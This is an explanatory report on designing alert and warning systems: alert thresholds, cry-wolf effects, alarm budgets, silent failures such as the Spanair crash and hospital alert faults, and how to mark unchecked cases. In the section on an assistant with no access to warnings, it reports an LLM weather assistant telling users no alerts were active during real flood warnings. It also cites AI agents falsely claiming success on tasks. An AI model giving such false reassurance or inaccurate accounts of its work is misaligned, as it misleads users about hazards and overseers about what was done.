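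| Experiment | Could students check an alert? | Usual response when 10% of alerts were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Acted on only about 16% of alerts by the second half |
| 2 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Checked the alert |
| 3 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Checked the alert |
| 4 | Yes, but with an additional task to do | Ignored the alert |

In the first experiment, 35 students had a system whose alerts were correct half the time or less. Sixteen of them ignored more than 90% of alerts, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. When at least 70% of alerts were correct, most students acted on almost every one.

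Students who ignored unreliable alerts were following their incentives. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they missed a faulty container or reworked a good one. Because the penalty was the same for both errors and they had no way to check, their best policy was to act on alerts only when more than half were correct. They also had more time for the arithmetic. Their behavior therefore doesn't show that people stop responding whenever fewer than half of alerts are correct. Where missing a hazard does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting on an alert can make sense even if only 1 in 100 is correct.

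The cry-wolf effect almost vanished in the second experiment, where students could open an image that showed with certainty whether the container was faulty. Checking the image was the most common response in every group except the one in which 90% of alerts were correct. Even when nine alerts in ten were false, students rarely ignored them, and they made the right decision after 98% of alerts. Groups with more reliable alerts did worse because their members more often acted without checking. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference.

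However, checking alerts reduced the amount of other work students completed. In the three groups with the least reliable alerts, students completed about 61 chemical orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. When the researchers gave students a third task, those with the least reliable system went back to ignoring most alerts, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Students whose alerts were correct 30% of the time still checked most of them.

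These results suggest that designers can set a lower threshold when users can check an alert quickly and conclusively, because a false alarm then takes only the time needed to check it. Designers should be less confident that this applies to a busy ward. The lowest accuracy in these experiments was also far higher than in the 90% system with a 5% false-alarm rate, where only 1.8% of alerts are correct. The students' mistakes could not harm anyone, and a nurse who has ignored a real alert once may behave differently afterward.

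Manzey and colleagues recommend ordering operators to respond to every alert, whatever its accuracy, in dangerous settings where checking is impossible. They note that airlines usually require pilots to do this when a collision avoidance system warns of another aircraft. Such a rule could keep the alerted miss rate low despite many false alarms, but operators would have to respond fully to each false alarm.

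False alarms might also change the silent miss rate, which would shift the best threshold again. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer found that students using a system prone to false alarms rechecked both its alerts and its all-clear signals more often when they thought they were screening for cancer, but not when they thought they were sorting tissue.

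### False alarms that people can explain

Two systems with the same share of false alarms can affect people quite differently. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, had 64 people drive in a simulator for about 27 minutes. The drivers encountered 12 harmless situations, such as a parking vehicle straightening up, and five dangerous ones that required braking or steering. A quarter had no collision warning, and another quarter had a system that warned only of the five dangers.

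The other two groups each received 12 extra warnings. One group heard them during the 12 harmless situations, so drivers could see what had triggered the system, while the other heard them at seemingly random times. In both groups, only 5 of 17 warnings (29%) were correct.

| | Warnings only for real dangers | Extra warnings with a visible cause | Extra warnings at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
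| Braked after an extra warning | – | 82% | 35% |

The difference carried over to four of the real dangers, which developed slowly enough for drivers to watch. Drivers who had heard understandable extra warnings braked more often than any other group. Drivers who had heard random ones slowed down less than those with an accurate system, and more often swerved instead. Lees and Lee suggest that these drivers had waited until braking was no longer enough. The type of warning system made no measurable difference in the fifth danger, when a parked car suddenly pulled out.

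Part of the gap in braking after extra warnings arose simply because the first group had both a warning and a vehicle to react to, while the second often had only a sound. The behavior at the later dangers is better evidence, because all the drivers with a warning system then faced the same vehicle and heard the same sound. But drivers who brake more readily are not necessarily safer. The understandable warnings also made people brake more in harmless situations, which could surprise the driver behind. Collisions were rare and roughly equal across the groups.

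False alarms did not always harm compliance. Half of the drivers also had to search for phrases on a touch screen. Among these distracted drivers, even those who received random false alarms released the accelerator sooner in the first four dangers than those with no warning system. Among drivers without the extra task, those who received random false alarms had a slower first reaction than those with no system.

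The extra warnings were much more frequent than warnings in ordinary driving. Lees and Lee cite a 49,000-mile road test in which drivers heard about one warning every 100 miles. The simulator gave 17 in roughly 16 miles. The study shows that the cause of a false alarm matters, but it is a poor guide to how many false alarms drivers will accept over a year.

A designer who has to lower a threshold should check which harmless cases will now trigger alerts. Extra alerts about patients who look somewhat unwell may do less damage than the same number caused by faulty sensors. The positive predictive value would be the same in both cases, so the designer cannot use it to predict how much the alerted miss rate will rise.

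### The mixed evidence from tornado warnings

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, as the cry-wolf effect would predict. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways, and casualty records do not show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

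Surveys of residents disagree about the link between false alarms and behavior. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people were less likely to take protective action in counties with a higher share of false warnings. But people's estimates of that share did not match their county's record. If lost trust causes the effect, people evidently lose it without keeping an accurate count of false warnings.

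Lim and colleagues (2019), in *"Cry Wolf" Effect?*, surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found no relationship between a county's record of false warnings and protective action. Residents who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to say they took shelter. One possible reason is that people who take tornadoes seriously pay more attention to warnings and notice more of the false ones. Both surveys relied on people's own accounts, and people may report acting more cautiously than they do.

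Raising the threshold to protect public trust is risky because it can lead to more missed tornadoes, which also damage trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events*, by Ripberger and colleagues (2015), found that people who thought the warning system made more errors of either kind had less trust in the National Weather Service. Those with less trust were less inclined to take shelter in response to a hypothetical warning.

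Explaining a false alarm may preserve some of that trust. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, Brenda Mackie advises agencies to tell the public why a false alarm happened. She says people who understand the reason usually respond just as well to the next warning, although repeated false alarms have a different effect from a single one. The note gives no figures for this, but the claim fits the behavior of the drivers who could see what had triggered their warnings. Mackie also reports that people disagree widely about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado passes two miles from a house, the agency might record a correct warning while the family inside considers it a false alarm.

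Field studies give less reason than laboratory studies to expect compliance to drop sharply at any particular share of false alarms. But they don't justify ignoring false alarms, because the study that measured deaths and injuries did find an effect.

### Alarm budgets

Instead of assigning a cost to a missed hazard, designers often set a limit on false alarms and choose the threshold that catches the most hazards within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. Setting the threshold this way requires only a sample of harmless cases, whereas the cost rule requires scores that are accurate probabilities.

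Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, use this approach for a system that warns of vehicles hidden behind buildings at blind junctions before the driver can see them. Microphones on the car's roof pick up the vehicles' engine and tire noise. The researchers tested the system on 83 short recordings from a stationary car, 42 of which contained a hidden vehicle approaching.

The system assesses sound in short, overlapping time windows, and the limit applies to the share of harmless windows it flags. It makes about ten assessments a second, or 36,000 an hour, so a 1% limit would allow 360 false alarms an hour if each flagged window produced a separate alarm. Flagged windows tend to come in runs, so the actual number was lower, but still high.

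| Limit on false alarms per window | False alarms per hour | Hidden vehicles detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 | – |
| 2% | 107 | 88% |
| 5% | 262 | 93% |

The hourly figures are very uncertain because the recordings contained only about six minutes of hazard-free sound. The rate of 58 an hour is based on six alarms, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate of 107 an hour runs from 19 to 214. To be reasonably sure that a system gives fewer than one false alarm an hour, a tester would need about three hours of harmless recordings with no alarms. Detecting hidden vehicles from a moving car would be much harder. When the researchers applied the 2% limit to recordings made while driving, the system detected only 29% of hidden vehicles.

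Even so, the example shows why an alarm budget should use units that matter to the person hearing the alarms. A nurse can say how many false alarms she can deal with in a shift, but not what rate per 15-minute score would be acceptable. The designer has to convert her limit into that rate by running the system on harmless cases, because the number of false alarms in a shift depends on how the flagged windows cluster.

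A false-alarm budget also implies a judgment about how much worse an overlooked hazard is than a false alarm. If a hospital limits the 90% system to a 1% false-alarm rate, its sensitivity falls to 73%, and catching one more hazard would then add about 80 false alarms. Given the miss rates from the prescribing experiment, refusing those extra alarms makes sense only if an overlooked hazard is less than about 115 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that considers it 1,000 times as bad has set its budget too low, unless extra alerts would make staff ignore the ones they already get.

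A practical weakness of the cost rule is that it needs accurate probabilities near the threshold. Xu and Sankar converted their system's raw scores into probabilities, which reduced the average gap between the stated risk and the observed frequency from 16.7 to 3.4 percentage points. That is good for a driver's risk display, but 3.4 points is about 24 times the 0.14% threshold in the prescribing example. An average gap also doesn't show how large the error is among low-risk cases, so a designer using such a low threshold has to check those cases separately. Alternatively, she can lower the threshold in steps, count the extra false alarms for each extra hazard caught, and stop when that number exceeds (m − a)L/C, which is 695 in the prescribing example.

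### Warnings that come too early

The ROC curve treats an alert as correct or false, but a warning about a developing danger also has to come at the right time. In *PaSBench-Video*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI models that can interpret video, using 481 clips leading up to an accident and 259 harmless ones. The clips showed driving, healthcare, home life and industrial work. For each accident, human annotators marked the first frame in which the danger was visible and the frame in which the accident began.

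The models received the video in three-second windows, only up to the current moment. To count as well timed, a model's first warning had to come after the danger became visible and at least one second before the accident. The strictest score also required the model to identify the danger correctly.

| Share of accident clips | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Any warning at least a second before the accident | 93.6% | 80.2% |
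| First warning well timed | 30.8% | 28.1% |
| First warning well timed and danger correctly identified | 20.0% | 14.3% |

No model scored above 20.0% on the strictest measure. For each of the 13 models, between 9% and 31% of first warnings were well timed. The more sensitive models gave warnings in more clips, but most of their additional warnings came before any danger was visible. The top row of the table, read alone, would make these models seem nearly ready to use.

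The models did worst in driving, where ordinary traffic looks much like the moments before a crash. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a well-timed first warning in 6.2% of the driving clips and a false alarm in 81.9% of the harmless ones. For clips from homes, the figures were 56.2% and 22.7%. Lowering the same model's threshold may therefore be reasonable in one setting and useless in another.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that greater sensitivity brings more warnings without better ones, but their results are slightly more favorable than that. Models with more false alarms also tended to score higher on the strictest measure, with a correlation of 0.64, so some of the extra warnings must have been correct. This correlation compares different models, and the researchers did not vary the threshold within any one of them. Another model might improve more if its threshold were lowered.

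The timing rule may also have counted some useful warnings as too early, because annotators chose the later frame when they were unsure when a danger became visible. A model that detected a faint sign before that frame would have lost credit for its warning. This probably doesn't explain most of the early warnings, since the models also gave so many in harmless traffic. The results cover only models available by May 2026.

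A warning that comes before anything looks wrong could be especially damaging to compliance. It would seem to a driver much like the random alarms in the simulator, and she might stop heeding warnings before the danger appears. A system that warns constantly will also almost always have given some warning before an accident, so evaluators should score the first warning separately, as this benchmark does.

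### Muting repeated alerts

Many systems warn repeatedly about the same event, which adds to users' burden without telling them anything new. Handler and colleagues propose "snoozing", in which the system suppresses further alerts for a set time after giving one. They argue that this can often remove false and redundant alerts without missing more events.

Ordinary accuracy figures can make muting repeat alerts look harmful. In one example, a monitor checks every ten seconds whether a patient is likely to have a cardiac arrest in the next five minutes. In eight predictions covering two arrests, it gives two correct alerts for the first arrest, one false alarm, and no alert for the second arrest. Two of its three alerts are correct, or 67%. If the hospital muted the second correct alert, which added no new information, the figure would fall to 50%, although staff would still learn of the same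 arrest and hear fewer alarms.

Handler and colleagues would instead score each alert by its value to staff. In their example, a hospital committee gives the first correct alert a benefit of 1, a false alarm a penalty of 1, and a redundant correct alert a penalty of 0.2. The total benefit is then 45% of the sum of benefits and penalties without muting, and 50% with muting.

Counting each prediction separately can also hide missed events. Suppose two monitors each make ten predictions before every arrest. The first gives ten correct alerts before half of the arrests and none before the others. The second gives five before every arrest. Both have a sensitivity of 50% per prediction, but the first misses half of the arrests and the second misses none. The designer should therefore choose the threshold based on the share of events preceded by at least one useful alert.

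Muting a monitor after a false alert is dangerous because the next alert may be real. If a patient's monitor gives one false alarm a day and the hospital mutes it for eight hours each time, no alert can reach staff for a third of the day. If hazards are equally likely at any hour, a sensitivity of 90% falls to 60%, and misses quadruple. The loss could be worse because the sickest patients probably trigger the most false alarms, so their monitors are muted the longest. But an earlier false alarm might have led staff to watch the patient more closely.

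In the simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, muting sepsis alerts for eight hours left the software barely better than chance, which suggests that this loss can be serious. A mute of a few minutes would suit a monitor that repeats its forecast every ten seconds, but sepsis can develop over many hours, and a patient's condition may change completely during an eight-hour mute. The system could also end the mute early if the score rose well above its level at the last alert, or if it detected a different hazard. These choices change both sensitivity and the number of false alarms that reach staff, so the designer should set the threshold with the muting rule already in place.

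## Telling "checked and clear" apart from "not checked"

A clear result leaves the screen blank, but so does a muted monitor, broken software or a case nobody examined. A designer can make "checked, nothing found" look different from "not checked", which a better alert threshold cannot do. The cleanest experiment on whether people respond to that difference used news headlines.

### What people infer from a missing label

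Fact-checkers who put warnings on false news stories can check only some of them, so a headline with no warning may have passed a check or never had one. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) modeled what a rational reader would conclude. The reader starts with a belief about whether the headline is true, and estimates how likely the fact-checkers are to have checked it and to have made a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the absence of a warning should then increase the reader's belief that the headline is true.

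Suppose that half of 100 headlines are false, and that fact-checkers examine half of the true ones and half of the false ones without making mistakes. They put warnings on 25 false headlines, which leaves 75 without a warning, 25 of them false. An unlabeled headline now has a 33% chance of being false, down from 50%. If they examined only a tenth of each group, the chance would fall to 47%.

In general, if fact-checkers examine a share c of the headlines and misjudge a share e of those, a missing warning multiplies the odds that a headline is false by:

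(1 − c(1 − e)) / (1 − ce)

This is again the negative likelihood ratio, for a system with sensitivity c(1 − e) and false-alarm rate ce. The ambiguity disappears if the fact-checkers also label the true headlines they have verified. In the example, the 50 unlabeled headlines would then be the ones nobody examined. Half would be false, so a reader would learn nothing from a missing label.

Pennycook and colleagues tested this on 1,568 social media users who were willing to share political content. Each saw 32 headlines, half of them false, and said whether they would consider sharing each one. One group saw no labels, another saw "FALSE" stamped on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true ones. The researchers explained the labels beforehand and said that a fact-checking website had examined three quarters of the headlines.

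| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, labeled | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabeled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unlabeled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, labeled | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had labels, people became more willing to share false headlines without labels. Adding "TRUE" labels removed this effect and slightly reversed it. But it also made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked.

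People had good reason to trust unlabeled headlines more when the only labels were "FALSE", because just 4 of the 20 unlabeled headlines in that group were false, compared with 16 of 32 in the group with no labels. But 38.3% later said that fact-checkers had verified the unlabeled headlines, although the instructions had explained that some had not been checked. In the group that saw both kinds of label, 16.0% said so.

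The warnings still did more good than harm. Averaged over all 16 false headlines, willingness to share fell from 29.8% with no labels to about 21% with "FALSE" labels and 17% with both kinds of label. By these figures, warnings would increase the sharing of false headlines only if fewer than about a third of those headlines carried one. The real threshold may be lower, since people may infer less from a missing label when they think most headlines go unchecked.

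The effect was tiny in the paper's other study, in which 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. Half of the 12 false headlines carried a small note saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of the false headlines without notes rose from 0.220 to 0.229. The notes lowered the average for the headlines that carried them only to 0.187, and Pennycook and colleagues suggest that many people did not notice or understand the notes. What people infer from a missing label may therefore depend on how noticeable the labels are, though the two studies also asked different questions and labeled different shares of the headlines.

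Saying in a survey that one might share a headline is very different from prescribing a drug. A more important difference is that every "TRUE" label in the experiment was correct. An alert system that marked cases without an alert "checked and clear" would also mark every hazard it examined and missed, and people might search those cases even less. The experiment shows that removing the ambiguity changes behavior, but it does not measure the harm from a wrong all-clear.

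### An assistant with no access to warnings

Users have to interpret a blank screen themselves, but an AI assistant may tell them outright that there is nothing to worry about. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) describes testing a version of his weather assistant that had no access to official alerts. During a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, it stated that no alerts were active, although the US National Weather Service had issued two.

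To find out how often this happens, Fadurudeen recorded official alerts over four days in October 2026 and replayed them to several versions of the assistant, all using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. He tested 69 cases with an active alert and 32 without one. In the table, "alarm" means the assistant rated the danger above "none".

| Version of the assistant | Implied calm during an active alert | Any alarm in a quiet case | Alarm of at least "moderate" in a quiet case |
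|---|---|---|---|
| No alert data | 26 of 69 | 97% | 47% |
| No alert data, with an instruction to disclose this | 31 of 69 | 100% | 47% |
| Alert data, neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 87.5% | 3% |
| Alert data, full prompt | 0 of 66 | 0% | 0% |

Instructing the assistant to say that it could not see live alerts did not help. The assistant disclosed this in 12 answers, but 31 others described calm conditions or no immediate threat. The difference between 26 and 31 could easily be chance. Fadurudeen contrasts this result with *Failure-Transparent Agents*, a 2026 benchmark in which an instruction to be transparent cut AI agents' false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. The results may differ because the tools in that benchmark failed outright, whereas the weather assistant received no error to report.

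Real alert data removed the false reassurance, but with a neutral prompt the assistant still raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 quiet cases. The versions without data did this even more often and rated the danger much higher, so the data was not the cause. The neutral prompt did not explain how to treat an empty list of alerts. Adding one sentence that told the assistant to state plainly that there were no active alerts and not to invent urgency cut the 28 cases to 10. Removing the same sentence from the full prompt made almost no difference, so something else in that prompt must have had a similar effect.

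The full system also has a separate status for places the weather service does not cover. The model receives the word "unsupported" instead of an empty list of alerts. Fadurudeen recommends that every such assistant distinguish between finding no alert and not checking for one.

His results are rough because he built the system and labeled every answer himself. He also wrote the final labeling scheme after a first pass had counted false reassurance in 9.1% of the full system's answers, and under the new scheme the rate was zero. The large gap between the versions with and without data would probably remain even if some answers were mislabeled. The test covered one model and hardly any tornado, heat or hurricane alerts, and he did not examine how users would respond to the answers.

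### Warnings that stopped working without a sign

On August 20, 2008, Spanair flight 5022 crashed just after takeoff from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wings that give extra lift at low speed. The MD-82's takeoff warning system should have sounded when they advanced the throttles, but it stayed silent. The official Spanish investigation could not establish why (CIAIAC, *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, 2011).

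Investigators examined a relay that signals whether the aircraft is on the ground or in the air. The takeoff warning works only on the ground. The same relay switches on a heater for the outside temperature probe, which should run only in flight. The pilots had turned back from the runway earlier that day because the probe was far too hot. A relay stuck in its flight position would explain both the overheating and the failure of the takeoff warning, but tests on the recovered relay found evidence only of a fault affecting the heater.

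When investigators disconnected this relay's power on a similar aircraft, the takeoff warning stopped working, and the only abnormal reading in the cockpit was the probe's high temperature. CIAIAC concluded that the crew could hardly have connected that reading to the failed warning, and the mechanics who came to fix the probe did not know of the connection either.

In 2007, a related aircraft took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted and no warning. CIAIAC found that the aircraft's systems were in flight mode, and the crew discovered a tripped circuit breaker for the ground relay. They had trouble spotting it because the white band that marks a tripped breaker had turned gray with use.

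This does not show that the Spanair pilots skipped their checks because they trusted the warning. CIAIAC links their omissions to poor crew coordination after an unplanned interruption. But the warning was one of the last defenses against such a mistake. Pilots had reported 52 takeoff warnings to a NASA database in cases that did not end in an accident, which suggests that working warnings often catch these errors.

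Hospital alerts can fail silently for much longer. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated how many alerts were missing or extra by comparing each alert's count with its usual pattern.

| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
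| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's code changed, but the alert's rule did not | 9,774 missing alerts | Over three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone edited the rule, apparently by accident | 176,708 missing alerts | 850 days |
| Reminders of many kinds | A software upgrade introduced an error | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart patients | A drug-classification service lost its data | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |

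Users quickly reported the two faults that produced extra alerts, but the faults that stopped alerts were found only by other means. A researcher discovered the amiodarone fault by chance while demonstrating the software with fictional patients. The team then charted all 201 active alerts and noticed the gap in lead-testing alerts. That fault had already ended because someone had removed the mistaken conditions from the rule without recording the change. The number of children affected is unknown, but it is much smaller than the number of missing alerts because the software often repeats an alert for the same child.

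The amiodarone fault was especially hard to see because patients already taking the drug kept its old code and continued to trigger alerts. The system missed only new patients, and the alert did not apply to them until they had taken the drug for a year. The number of alerts therefore fell slowly instead of dropping to zero.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 hospital information officers, 27 of whom had experienced at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and nine had found them through continuing tests. A hospital that waits for users to complain will mostly hear about extra alerts. The sample was not representative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports that similar faults recurred across organizations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*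 (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, including some in which alerts failed to appear.

### Showing that the system is running

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to tell users about a fault. Students missed 49% of hazards when they worked unaided and 78% when the alerts failed silently. If doctors had the same miss rates, announcing a breakdown would prevent them from overlooking about 29 of every 100 hazards that arose during it, although the experiment probably exaggerated the gap.

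After the Spanair crash, CIAIAC recommended new rules requiring that either no single fault can disable the takeoff warning or the crew gets a clear signal when it fails. A backup component adds expense and weight, but it keeps the warning working if one part fails. A fault signal is usually cheaper, but when it appears, the crew must do without the warning or stay on the ground.

A status light can also reassure people too much. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, a green "OK" light stayed on while the automation was missing a fault. Displaying a fact about the system, such as "last check completed at 10:42", would be safer than displaying a judgment about the hazard. The time also stops advancing if the program freezes, so someone who looks at it can tell. A separate program can monitor the time and raise an alarm when it falls behind, but that program needs maintenance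 too.

Status lights also show only the faults their designers connected to them. The MD-82 had a light for failures of the unit that generates the warning sounds, but nothing in the cockpit showed that a wrong signal from the relay had disabled the takeoff warning.

A self-test can cover the whole path if it feeds in a known hazard and confirms that the alert reaches the user. In hospital software, the hazard could be a fictional patient who has taken amiodarone for over a year without a thyroid test. A test patient created before the drug's code changed would have kept the old code and still triggered the alert, so the test would have missed the fault. Wright and colleagues recommend testing new and existing rules in the live system after every change to the alerts and every major upgrade. They also advise having someone other than the rule's author run the tests.

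A successful test shows only that the system worked at that moment. Spanair required pilots to test the takeoff warning before the first flight of the day, and the crash happened on the second. Suppose an aircraft makes five flights a day and a lasting fault is equally likely to begin on any of them. Testing only before the first flight would leave an average of two later flights that day without a working warning, while testing before every flight would leave none. Either schedule can miss an intermittent fault. The accident aircraft's recorder showed that the probe had overheated on the ground six times before, never on the first flight of the day. If the relay had also been disabling the warning those times, the daily test would have missed it every time.

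More frequent tests take up time and attention, so operators tend to drop them unless someone insists. In 1987, after a similar crash in Detroit, the manufacturer recommended a test before every flight, yet Spanair's procedures still did not require one 21 years later. European regulators made the test mandatory within months of the Madrid crash, but US regulators issued only a recommendation, which CIAIAC considered too weak.

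People can also mistake test alerts for real ones. An early version of Fadurudeen's data contained ten tsunami warnings, all of them tests. The weather service had labeled them as tests, but his software did not read the label, so the live assistant could have presented them to users as real. Anyone who sends test alerts needs to confirm that every program downstream recognizes them as tests.

Counting alerts is an easy addition to testing. The lead alert should have appeared about 208 times a day, so a single weekday without one would have been suspicious. The method works less well for gradual declines like that of the amiodarone alert, which fell short by about 29% over the whole period. Comparing each week with the one before would probably have shown nothing unusual. It works worst for rare alerts. If an alert appears once a month on average, three months without one will happen by chance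 about 5% of the time, so a real fault could go unnoticed for that long. Rare alerts therefore need test cases more than common ones do.

### Making faults visible by default

The Boston faults also show that missing data can either suppress or trigger an alert, depending on how the rule is written. The lead rule had acquired conditions about sex and smoking with no values filled in. The software treated these conditions as unmet, so the alert never appeared. The heart-disease rule gives an alert when a patient with coronary artery disease is not taking any drug on a certain list. When the classification service reported that the list was empty, every such patient appeared untreated, and the software showed alerts for all of them.

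Neither result is good, but people noticed the second fault almost immediately. Designers can make this choice deliberately by asking what the user would see if each input were missing. On the MD-82, a relay without power gives the same signal as it does in flight, which turns off the takeoff warning. A "takeoff warning unavailable" message triggered by a lost signal would have revealed that kind of fault.

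Visible faults interrupt people's work. The heart-disease fault produced about 3,700 needless alerts a day, and staff still took several weeks to find and fix the cause. A single message that the check was unavailable would have been as visible and far less tiring. Aviation rules do not allow an MD-82 to depart with its takeoff warning out of order, so every mistaken fault message could delay a flight. If such messages are usually wrong, crews may learn to reset the system and depart.

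Failures can also be more likely in dangerous cases. Four of the 585 requests in Fadurudeen's main test produced no answer, and three of these concerned places with an active alert. He suspects that complicated alerts used up nearly all of the length allowed for an answer. Software that displays nothing after such a failure would give no warning in some of the cases where that is most misleading.

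### A separate result for cases not assessed

A system that is running properly may still be unable to judge a case, such as an unreadable retinal photograph or a newly arrived patient with no blood count. It could then report "not assessed" instead of a low score or a clear result.

Somebody has to deal with each case marked "not checked". In the earlier coverage example, 5,000 of 100,000 cases never reached the system, and 5 of them contained a hazard. If a manual check takes one minute and finds half of the hazards, people would need about 33 hours to find one hazard in this group. They would need about 320 hours to find one among the cases that the 90% system examined without raising an alert. Marking the unchecked cases lets people spend their time where they would find roughly ten times as many hazards per hour.

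A "not assessed" result also makes the remaining silent cases look safer, so people may check those less. At the miss rates from the prescribing experiment, doctors would overlook about 3.9 of the 5 unassessed hazards if the screen were blank, and about 2.5 if it showed that nobody had checked. The system also misses 9.5 hazards on average among the cases it examines. If doctors' miss rate for those hazards rose from 78% to 93%, they would miss about 1.4 more of them, which would cancel the gain. A "not assessed" result would therefore do more good than harm unless people almost stopped checking the cases without it. The margin is smaller if people were already checking carefully, because the result would then prevent fewer misses.

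A "not assessed" result stops being useful if the system returns it too often. If a third of all cases came back this way, staff could not check them all and would start to ignore the result. But developers are tempted to use it too rarely, because a product that gives a result for over 99% of eyes looks more useful than one that gives a result for 93%. A buyer can ask for sensitivity calculated over every case, with unassessed hazards counted as misses unless the workflow sends them to a person.

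### Stating what the system checked, and until when

Some gaps apply to every case, so the system can describe them in advance. A message such as "no interaction found between these drugs; doses not checked" would have shown the students in the prescribing experiment what they still had to check. Such a message is more useful than a general statement that software makes mistakes, because the user can act on it.

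With a database of drug interactions, such a statement is harder to write than it looks. Most pairs of drugs have no entry. Some of these pairs have a good record of safe use together, and others have been studied little. A program that displayed "no entry" for every such pair would show the same message on nearly every order. To separate the two groups, the database's editors would have to record which pairs they had reviewed and found harmless, which is far more work than listing the dangerous ones. Until they do, the accurate message is "no listed interaction", and a doctor still has to judge how much that means for an unusual combination like the one Chloe Burgess was taking.

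Forecasts also need an expiry time. The system Handler and colleagues describe, which makes a 24-hour prediction at midnight, could display "no event predicted before midnight tonight". At 11 p.m., a nurse would see that the forecast covered only one more hour. For drug checks, the result should expire when something relevant changes, such as a new prescription or a blood test showing that the patient's kidneys are failing. Each expiry requires more attention or computing time, and a very short expiry time would fill the screen with expired results. The system can avoid most of this by repeating the check automatically and displaying an expired result only when the repeat fails.

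Every added line of text draws attention away from the alerts. A doctor who signs a hundred harmless orders a day will soon stop reading a scope statement that never changes. The statement probably belongs in training and beside the result on request, while the main screen shows only differences from normal coverage.

### When the instrument is at its limit

A warning can also falsely reassure people if it includes a number that is too low. When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off northeastern Japan on March 11, 2011, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a tsunami warning within three minutes. Ozaki (2012) acknowledges in *JMA Tsunami Warning Improvement Plan* that the agency's first estimates of the earthquake's size and the height of the waves were far too low.

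Scientific American's *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* explains that the error arose because the system used seismic readings from the first minute after an earthquake began. Very large earthquakes last longer than that, so the system tended to underestimate them and their tsunamis. Its largest errors therefore made the most dangerous tsunamis seem safer than they were. Someone whose house stood above the forecast height could reasonably have concluded that it was safe to stay.

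The agency changed what the first warning contains, because waiting for better readings would have used up time that people needed to escape. For earthquakes of magnitude 8 or above, it now gives no height at first and warns of "the possibility of a huge tsunami". The new warnings began in March 2013, and according to The Japan Times' *new tsunami alerts set to debut* (2013), they give specific heights only once the agency can predict them accurately. *Tsunami Warning Improvement*, by Ozaki, Nagaoka and colleagues, also lists measures to keep the first magnitude estimate from being too low.

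This solution depends on knowing in advance where the instrument becomes unreliable. The agency could set its limit at magnitude 8 because it understood why its estimates failed above that point. A designer can look for similar limits by checking whether a system's largest errors occur at one end of its scale. Beyond the limit, the display should show "above range" or a lower bound that users cannot mistake for an estimate.

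Some users need the missing number. A harbor official, for example, cannot compare "huge" with the height of a seawall, and may have to order a full evacuation where a partial one would have been enough. *Differences in Subjective Estimation of Risks* (Gyoba, 2014) notes that the revised system uses three verbal descriptions of height, and that people need some knowledge of how disasters happen to understand such information. Some large earthquakes produce only small tsunamis, so the new wording will sometimes cause alarm that a correct number would have prevented. The agency has accepted more of these false alarms so that fewer first warnings understate a disaster.

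## Graded alerts, reading order and checks that continue in silence

Even when a screen separates "checked and clear" from "not checked", a case that scored just under the threshold looks the same as one that scored far below it. A graded alert shows how likely the hazard is, for example with a red signal, an amber signal or none. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such signals in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988) and found that they could help people divide attention between two tasks.

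### What an amber level adds

The 90% system in the earlier example gives an alert for 5% of harmless cases. Suppose its designer adds an amber signal for the next 5%. On the same ROC curve, the 100,000 cases then divide as follows.

| | Hazards | Harmless cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full alert | 90 | 4,995 | 1 in 57 |
| Amber | 5 | 4,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Silent | 5 | 89,910 | 1 in 18,000 |

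Without the amber level, the 5,000 amber cases would be silent, and users would reasonably assume that these cases carried the average risk for a silent case, 1 in 9,500. Their actual risk is 1 in 1,000, the same as before the system examined them. With the one-minute check described earlier, people need about 33 hours to find one hazard among the amber cases, and about 600 hours among the cases that are silent even with the amber level.

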